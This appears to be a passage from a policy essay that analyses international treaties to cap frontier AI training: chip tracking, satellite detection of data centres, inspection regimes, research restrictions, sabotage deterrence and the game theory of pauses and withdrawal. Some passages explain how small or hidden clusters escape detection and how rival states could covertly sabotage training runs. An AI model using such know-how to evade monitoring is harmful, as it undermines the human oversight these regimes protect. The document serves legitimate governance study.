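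The draft is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips. A chip is useful for a few years, but a factory can keep making chips for much longer, so a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The United States and China would therefore both have to approve any sale of the equipment, even to another member.

Smugglers seem to have got many chips past American export controls, but a treaty would have a large advantage over those controls because the governments of the receiving countries would have promised to help enforce it.

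China is harder to cover than the world figures suggest, because Chinese companies increasingly buy Chinese chips. An agreement would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's growing supply chain and still consider monitoring feasible. They may be right technically, but Beijing built this industry partly to escape American control over its chip supply, and it would now have to show American inspectors how the factories work.

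Taiwan presents a diplomatic problem because it makes most of the chips and China doesn't recognise its government. Taiwan's three-way arrangement with the United States and the IAEA is a usable precedent. It lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Tracking new chips does not account for the millions already installed. *How to Catch a GPU* reports Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. The paper suggests that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

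An inspector can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch has identified sites that hold about 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. To remove it, the operator needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, even though the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. That is unusual for a building of this size, since only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

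A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is roughly what 100 H100s use. Millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of electricity.

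The paper concludes that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much worse below that. The 10-megawatt boundary comes from one analysis, which used a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. The largest site it missed drew 3.2 megawatts, so the sample is little evidence of how well the program would find sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so they may do considerably better.

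They may also do worse, because a government would try to hide a secret data centre, perhaps inside a factory that already used a lot of power. *How to Catch a GPU* considers 100,000 H100s difficult to conceal but can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. The times below assume the chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
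|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 289 days |

Satellite monitoring suits a ban at 10^27 FLOP fairly well, because a secret project would need about 80,000 H100s to break it within a year. Breaking MIRI's proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take about 80, and nobody has a dependable way to find 80 chips from outside. The strictest proposals are therefore also the hardest to enforce against secret projects. But if runs of 10^25 FLOP are already dangerous, easier enforcement isn't a reason to choose the higher limit, since even a perfectly enforced ban at 10^27 would permit them.

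The proposals differ in how much attention they give to finding hidden sites. According to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*, the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include no measures for this. MIRI's draft relies on satellites to find large sites and on each government's own powers to find the rest. A government can require owners to report their chips, and it can examine sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and search suspicious premises. Under the draft, each government would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into a declared site.

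This would probably work against a company or a smuggler. It works much less well if the government is hiding the chips, and Scher and colleagues admit that a country could deliberately undermine its own search. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. That omission is serious because each would worry mostly about the other's government.

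### Inside a declared site

Inspectors can learn much more about a site once it has been declared. MIRI's draft would give them a register of the site's chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and the host country's government would update it every 90 days. Inspectors would have continuing physical access, at least at first. They would install tamper-proof cameras, measure the site's power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the work the operator declared. They should also be able to reach any site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

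Even with these checks, inspectors would have trouble telling RL rollouts from ordinary use. Under the draft, if inspectors can't be sure what a group of chips is doing, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. Inspectors can also require slower connections between chips, which makes pretraining impractical but would hinder generating rollouts much less.

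*How to Catch a GPU* treats the misuse of monitored chips as a problem that authorities can solve, because as a last resort they can cut the power to the building. This is hard to fault technically, but it seems politically optimistic. A government would have to let foreign officials shut down a data centre that its banks and hospitals might depend on, merely because the officials weren't sure the chips were being used as agreed. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, switching off 100,000 H100s costs $4.8 million a day, which would put inspectors under pressure to accept weak evidence of compliance.

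Chips that can reliably report their own activity could reduce the number of shutdowns. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such chips would take two to five years to develop if they had to work even when a competent state was secretly trying to defeat them. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips. Until then, inspections would need a lot of people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. If the United States and China each stationed two inspectors at each of 1,325 data centres, the higher estimate for sites above 10 megawatts, they would need 5,300 inspectors. Many of those sites hold few AI chips, but companies have built more sites since 2023.

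That inspectorate would be big, but not absurdly so. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. For declared sites, Martin and Kelly are probably right that outsiders can audit such limits once the tools exist.

The draft allows lighter inspection at military and intelligence sites, with more automatic monitoring and fewer foreigners in the building. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to sign without a concession like this, but a government that wanted to cheat at a declared site would choose a military or intelligence one.

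### Who gives the orders, and who carries them out

MIRI's draft creates an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, to set policy and approve the budget. The Coalition Technical Body operates under the Council, and its director-general serves a four-year term and runs the inspections. If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general can lower the thresholds at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council confirms it. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto what the technical body does.

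The veto can stop a training run, but it can also stop an inspection that might uncover a secret one. A run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both countries' inspectors, so it doesn't start if they disagree. The Council also approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites a country hasn't declared. On its own, the consensus rule would let each power block a visit to its own suspicious building. The draft partly makes up for this by encouraging the two countries to investigate each other with their own satellites and spies.

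Other writers would give more countries a say. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, complains that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work or evaluate a training run. He points to the IAEA as a precedent, because its inspections give some assurance to countries that could never build an inspection system themselves. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed creating an international AI agency. It also summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's argument that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil should jointly require safety tests and independent audits for access to their markets.

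A council of just the United States and China may be the only body whose inspectors both countries would let into their data centres, and MIRI's draft allows it to add members later. A larger body would look more legitimate, and smaller countries have as much to lose from a disaster, but it would still need permission to inspect an American or Chinese data centre. Other countries could use access to their markets as leverage, but only over models that companies sell.

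Whoever runs the inspectorate, its staff can't arrest anyone or cut off a building's electricity by force, so national authorities would have to do that. The United States did something similar in 1998, when Congress passed a law applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies after the country had ratified it. Under MIRI's draft, most data centres could stay in private hands, but if the US government seized chips to move them to a monitored site, the Constitution would require it to pay for them.

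The US government can also act faster than it passes laws. By Accascina's account, an export-control order in the summer of 2026 took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later the Commerce Department let about a hundred American institutions use it again. He writes that the White House made both decisions. The order concerned access to a finished model, not a training run, but it suggests that a determined administration wouldn't need years to stop a company. It is also a reminder that the inspectorate would depend on the president's cooperation.

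Chinese regulators are even more dependent on their government, since they answer to the State Council and ultimately to the Communist Party. This may matter little when a private company breaks the rules, because the authorities could presumably close a data centre as quickly as they raided the producers of CFC-11. But if the leadership wanted a training run, no Chinese official could stop it, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to order one to. Other countries would therefore have to monitor the sites themselves and treat the Chinese regulator's reports as statements from the government.

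American regulators are formally more independent, and the press and the courts make it harder to keep an order secret. A Chinese negotiator might still question whether that independence would matter if the president decided that national security required a large training run.

### Restricting research

A limit on computation gets weaker as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after two years a run of about 10^23 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^24 today. Their treaty would therefore also restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific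 tasks, would remain legal.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by one of the same researchers, examines whether anyone could check compliance. It lists 28 mechanisms, from whistleblowers to sting operations, and leaves open exactly which research to ban.

Looking for computers helps investigators less here than it does with large training runs. Peter Barnett studied the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that researchers had developed about half of them using less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a bigger machine. If the big machines are all at monitored sites, inspectors can check the training code there for undeclared methods.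 This could catch a team that brought its discovery to a monitored site, but not one that also had a large hidden cluster.

Watching the researchers might be easier. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Authorities could interview them, track where they work, and put full-time auditors in the companies most likely to break the rules. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets better than a human reader would, provided nobody had tampered with the system.

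Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family. Formal inspection powers might be less effective. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

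A ban would also discourage most researchers even without inspections, since they want legal jobs and their employers want legal products. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by about 10 per cent a year instead of by two-thirds. Progress may not slow in proportion, though, because the people who continued would include the most determined researchers, possibly with a government behind them.

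AI could also take over much of the research. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, without scientists who might reveal it. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people. But a copied model is much easier to hide than a person. If governments are going to agree on limits at all, this is a fairly strong argument for doing so before AI can do most of the research.

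American law might not permit a global limit on training to include a ban on publishing better training methods. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Nobody knows whether the Court would let Congress impose such a ban on training methods.

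### Lost benefits, surveillance and concentrated power

The most obvious objection to a limit is that it would also prevent good things. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up useful capabilities, harm the AI industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI. They reply that people could keep using existing models, and that the technical body could authorise runs above the ban's threshold for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. They think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies accepting the remaining losses.

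A rough calculation shows how much depends on that figure. Suppose unrestricted AI would prevent one death in ten, and a treaty delays that AI by ten years. About 60 million people die every year, so the delay leads to 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and the treaty halves it, the treaty saves 5 per cent of about 8 billion people on average, or 400 million. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the treaty saves 40 million, fewer than die because of the delay. The calculation leaves out future generations and the exemption for medical AI, which favour the treaty, and the benefits of AI other than longer lives, which favour going ahead. The halt Scher and colleagues have in mind could also last for decades, which would increase the losses from delay.

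In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides. They would rather define in advance the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. If companies passed that point, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would sacrifice much less than a ban if the danger never materialised.

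Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody can reliably recognise the point at which AI becomes dangerous, so governments have to stop well before it. Once a model is dangerous merely to run, authorities have to control every copy of it, which is much harder than preventing a large training run. Their argument is stronger if capabilities jump unexpectedly, but a later trigger makes more sense if capabilities rise smoothly enough for tests to give warning. The two groups agree that governments should pay for research on verification now, because neither plan could work as an agreement between rivals without verification.

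Surveillance is a more uncomfortable subject for the proposers. The chip rules would affect almost no private individuals, since few own more than 16 H100s, but the research rules could involve interviews with researchers, software that monitors their work computers, and official records of where they work. Scher warns that without safeguards, governments could use these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The draft treaty's commentary correctly points out that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance, but that offers little reassurance about the risk of abuse.

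The proposers' main reply is that the alternative would be worse. Scher and colleagues argue that if a company built a superintelligence that did what it was told, between one and ten people might end up with more power than anyone has ever had. A treaty that prevents this could reduce the danger of tyranny even though it involves some surveillance. This is a reasonable answer for people who expect superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade those who expect AI to develop slowly, because they would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a tyranny they consider remote. Governments could reduce the disagreement by starting with the least intrusive measures, such as whistleblower rewards and chip registers, and monitoring individuals only if those failed.

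A treaty would also concentrate power. Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulator that somebody could misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. MIRI's draft treaty could have that effect even if nobody misused the regulator. Companies that trained large models before the treaty could keep selling them, while a newcomer couldn't train anything comparable from scratch. Models that anyone can download would provide some competition, but a newcomer could improve them only within the post-training limit. Governments might have to regulate the older companies' prices or make them license their models to others, neither of which the proposals' numerical limits would do.

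## Would an agreement survive cheating, withdrawal and faster computers?

Suppose inspectors under a treaty like MIRI's find strong evidence of a forbidden training run. If a company started the run without its government's knowledge, the government can cut power to the building within hours, cheaply and with almost no risk of conflict. The hard case is breakout, in which a government itself returns to forbidden development, secretly or openly. Then nobody inside the country is likely to stop the run, so other governments have to respond.

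### How other governments could respond

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that suspects another of cheating first files a complaint. The accused must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unconvincing, the complainant can ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agrees, the accused has 24 hours to open the site. This is quick for arms control, since the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation alone, but it may still be too slow. Even if the Council decides at once, these steps can take six days, long enough for 10,000 H100s to perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the draft's limit for a new model.

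The Council can order more monitoring, make a country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. But because it decides by consensus, it can't find the United States or China in violation unless the accused country agrees. Enforcement between them therefore depends on what each is willing to do alone. The table roughly compares the options.

| Response | Time before it affects the run | Main cost | Risk of escalation |
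|---|---|---|---|
| The host government shuts the site | Hours | Lost computing services | Very low |
| Others cut off chips and trade | Months or years | Lost trade on both sides | Low to moderate |
| Others resume their own development | It doesn't stop the run | A second dangerous programme | Moderate, and the pause is over |
| Covert sabotage | Hours to months, depending on preparation | Exposed spies and hacking methods | Moderate if the victim finds out |
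| Attack on the data centre | Hours or days | Deaths and destruction | High, especially between nuclear powers |

The draft treaty explicitly allows force as a last resort. Any party with credible evidence that somebody is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits may sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must first try sanctions and similar measures, except in an emergency. It must also publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

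Writing these rules down could prevent some misunderstandings. But a country whose data centre has just been destroyed will probably dispute the evidence, and after the mistake over Iraq's weapons it would have good reason to. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that a training run is one.

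### Sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain governments by itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that a country that builds superintelligence threatens its rivals if it keeps control of the system and everyone if it doesn't, so the rivals have a reason to disable the project before it is finished.

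Rival governments also have the means to sabotage a training run. Spies can steal plans, insiders can corrupt training data, and hackers can quietly make a run perform badly or attack the data centre's cooling. Missiles could destroy the building. A government could put its data centre underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Each government therefore expects sabotage if it tries to dominate the others, and holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

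Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because nobody can yet verify compliance. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. MIRI's draft treaty includes that threat, so the two proposals are more similar than they sound. The main difference is that a treaty defines a forbidden run in advance, whereas under MAIM each government decides for itself which projects are dangerous enough to attack. To reduce the risk of mistakes, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

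*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions how long deterrence could last. Deterrence works only if each government believes its rivals might attack, and better chips and algorithms will probably make it temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider escalation a serious danger, although they acknowledge that a race increases that danger too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

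The weakest point of sabotage is probably detection, since a reinforcement learning run on 100 chips in an ordinary building is harder to find than a huge data centre. The victim of covert sabotage may also mistake it for a software fault. Supporters partly present this as an advantage, but a government that blames a fault has no reason to fear its rival. Destroying a data centre also doesn't destroy copies of the model held elsewhere. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the air strikes of 2025, and a model's parameters are much easier to move than uranium. Sabotage therefore looks more useful for backing up a treaty on large runs than for replacing one.

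### Countries that never join

Scher and colleagues think that if a treaty between the United States and China weren't enforced in other countries, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. MIRI staff, writing separately, worry that a pause joined only by careful countries would slow those countries down while reckless ones continue. Researchers might move to countries outside the agreement, and member governments might secretly send work there. Companies that had to pay for safety measures would lose business to foreign ones that didn't, and would lobby against membership.

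Under MIRI's proposed treaty, countries that join would get access to the members' data centres for permitted uses, and poorer ones would also get technical help and pay a smaller share of the monitoring costs. Countries that stay out could not buy advanced chips or the machines to make them, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Their supply of chips should then shrink as the ones they have wear out and become obsolete. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest, while those who gave it up could get funding for safer work. If a country outside the treaty still appeared to be building superintelligence, members could use force against it, as they could against each other.

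This would probably work well against a country that wanted to train a frontier model from scratch, provided all the countries with large stocks of chips had joined. MIRI calls their membership vital. It would work less well against a country that downloaded a capable model and trained it further on a few hundred old chips. There is also a legal objection to using force against a country outside the agreement, since a treaty doesn't normally bind a state that hasn't accepted it.

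### Why the response window shrinks

The remaining response is to restart one's own programme. Gan examines when the threat of restarting can hold an agreement together. In his example, two countries have paused, and the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the point where the leader stopped. The leader has those 12 months to respond, because Gan assumes it is too late to recover once the follower has caught up.

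Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race. A country that secretly advances and isn't caught in time gets 3.2, and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. With monitoring, cheating may be caught in time, and then the other country restarts and both get the race payoff of 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying.

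The less time there is to respond, the harder inspectors have to look to reach 32 per cent, and inspections cost money. An agreement can therefore hold only if

$$\eta\,\frac{\xi}{w} \le C - R$$

The left side is what each country pays for enough monitoring to deter a breakout. Here $w$ is the response window in months, $\xi$ measures how tempting it is to cheat (0.383 in the example), and $\eta$ is the price of monitoring (27). The right side is what each country gains by cooperating instead of racing, 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. With a window of 12 months, monitoring costs 0.86 and both countries are willing to pay. At 6.89 months it costs 1.5, which uses up the whole gain. If the window gets any shorter, at least one country is better off without the agreement.

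The longer the pause lasts, the less time the follower would need to catch up by cheating, even if both countries have obeyed until then. Both continue to install chips during the pause, mainly to serve customers, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. Their best AI models don't improve, so the follower stays as far behind as before. But if it starts to cheat in month 24, it has 16 times as much computing power as at the beginning, which in Gan's model makes its own research four times as fast. It can then catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The time falls by about half rather than three-quarters because the follower also absorbs what the leader already knows, and extra chips don't speed that up in the model.

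A detection system that is good enough at first can therefore become too slow without anybody noticing. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret programme would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later, when the follower would need only 8.6 months.

### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

In Gan's main example, the window falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, the last date at which both countries would voluntarily continue. The dates change considerably with the assumptions.

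| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from the leader's knowledge, not 81% | 2.5 |
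| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |
| The leader would get 60% of the control over AI in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |

Shared safety research helps by making the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. Gan cuts the assumed risk of catastrophe while both comply by a simulated 32 per cent, from 10 to 6.8 per cent. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent. With monitoring at half price, the date of 31.8 months comes from the planned 36-month length of the pause, because after that date the pause will end before a cheat could catch up.

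None of these figures predicts how long a real treaty would last. Gan says he had no evidence to guide the values he gave to survival and to control over AI, and both affect the payoffs. The dates apply to one review of the agreement at a time, so governments could still renegotiate. But the periods they imply are short compared with what some proposals require. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, has the United States and China pause for 60 months, from 2035 to 2040.

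Gan's standard for monitoring is also rather lenient. At the start of the pause, inspectors can take 31 months on average to find a secret programme and still deter cheating. If they took six years, as long as outsiders took to notice the CFC-11 emissions, their chance of finding a cheat within 12 months would be about 15 per cent, less than half of what deterrence requires. Under Gan's standard, a government that cheats anyway, perhaps because it misjudges its interests, succeeds 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 10 per cent, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

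The assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself may also make cheating look more attractive than it is. A follower could, for example, use such a lead to attack or intimidate the other country. In Gan's physical model, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts in month 36 and still finishes first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

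The danger of a race can make an agreement harder to enforce. Gan's simulation gives a race an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather wait and hope than restart development, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research takes 6.1 months to reduce the danger enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement then lasts until month 10.4. If full-speed development by one country carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the threat is believable immediately, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement can hold for only about three days. This weakens the case for relying on fear to enforce a treaty. A frightened government needs a way to stop the other side's run without starting its own.

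### Would a limit on chips help?

Gan's conclusion that the window must eventually become too short depends on computing power continuing to grow, which a treaty could limit directly. If both countries stopped adding chips when the pause began, his equation gives a catch-up time of about 15 months at every date, so the window wouldn't shrink. If a partial limit slowed the doubling of computing power from every six months to every year, the window would stay above 6.89 months until about month 42, after a 36-month pause had ended.

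Better algorithms would have much the same effect as more chips, though. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of algorithmic progress equivalent to doubling computing power every seven and a half months. If that progress continued and helped secret research as much as ordinary training, limiting chips alone would achieve little.

Scher and colleagues considered going further by having countries close chip factories and destroy their chips. A government that broke out of the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. Their draft instead lets production continue, because they think inspectors can monitor chips and because people would otherwise lose the AI services they already use. Gan's result is a fairly strong argument for something in between, such as letting countries replace worn-out chips but not add to the total.

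### Leaving the agreement

A government that no longer wants to comply can also leave openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined how earlier treaties on weapons and the environment handle withdrawal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other arms treaties let a country withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In practice the country mostly decides for itself whether that has happened, and the events may have little to do with the other parties. In 2002 the United States left its missile defence treaty with Russia, citing possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if members withdrew because a country outside it had begun to catch up.

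Negotiators could leave out a withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a country then usually has no right to leave unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. It could still try to justify leaving by arguing that circumstances had changed fundamentally and unforeseeably. Finke thinks this argument might succeed if a non-member gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had.

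Proposals for AI treaties differ on how much notice a country should give before withdrawing. Finke recommends four months. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) requires six, and Scher and colleagues require 12. Notice periods in earlier treaties range from three months for the Biological Weapons Convention to two years for the Washington Naval Treaty.

Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members who saw a non-member start to build one could therefore leave in time to stay ahead of it. If no non-member had a realistic chance of getting ahead, he would omit the clause. Scher and colleagues want a year because the departing country would first have to hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, under the supervision of the treaty's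 inspectors. Other countries could still use force against it after it left if it tried to build superintelligence.

This would protect the remaining members much better, but it would require a government that has just declared its supreme interests in danger to give up its most valuable computers. North Korea kept its plutonium when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a great power would be at least as hard to persuade. Members would therefore have to establish any control over the chips before a withdrawal. Scher and colleagues mention several possibilities. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's data centres. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working, or members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

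A reliable switch would cut the response time from months to minutes and remove much of the problem Gan describes. It would also let a rival, or a hacker who found the codes, shut down essential services. Governments might accept such switches in data centres that only do AI research, but probably not in others.

A country that withdraws from the agreement can't be made to give back what it has learned. Its researchers will remember their methods and may have kept copies of its models. If its inspectors have seen a rival's secrets, it may know more than when it joined. The agreement can at least ensure that some of this knowledge is about safety.

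### Ending the limit on purpose

None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies how the parties would know that they had achieved its purpose and could end it. This matters more for AI, because most supporters of a limit want to lift it eventually. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it, including broad agreement on methods for controlling superintelligence, a years-long record of solving related problems, and good protection against misuse. They would also want an internationally monitored project to take over development.

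Such conditions are hard to turn into a test that governments will accept. Experts could vote, but a government might weigh unemployment or military risks differently. A test of resistance to misuse is more objective, but it can mislead, as in a case Finke describes. Testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and no tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When anyone could try, several people did so within five days. A long period without accidents is also weak evidence, because the limit stops developers from building the more dangerous models. A government or company that wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

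Finke would therefore postpone the decision. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties still couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. An extension needs agreement, so a government that wanted to resume development could apparently refuse. Scher and colleagues' treaty, by contrast, has no end date, and only the Council can amend it, by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the limit in force indefinitely. That is safer if AI remains dangerous, but it sacrifices much more if AI doesn't.

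Whatever the conditions, the parties will also have to deal with the chips they have accumulated. If computing power doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold during a 36-month pause. In Gan's model, a leader that restarts then crosses the capability scale in 3.6 months instead of 18. He still expects the long pause to reduce the risk greatly, because he assumes that safety research done during the pause will keep working on later models. If that assumption is wrong, people would have very little time to notice. Finke envisages raising the limit in steps, which would allow tests before each increase.
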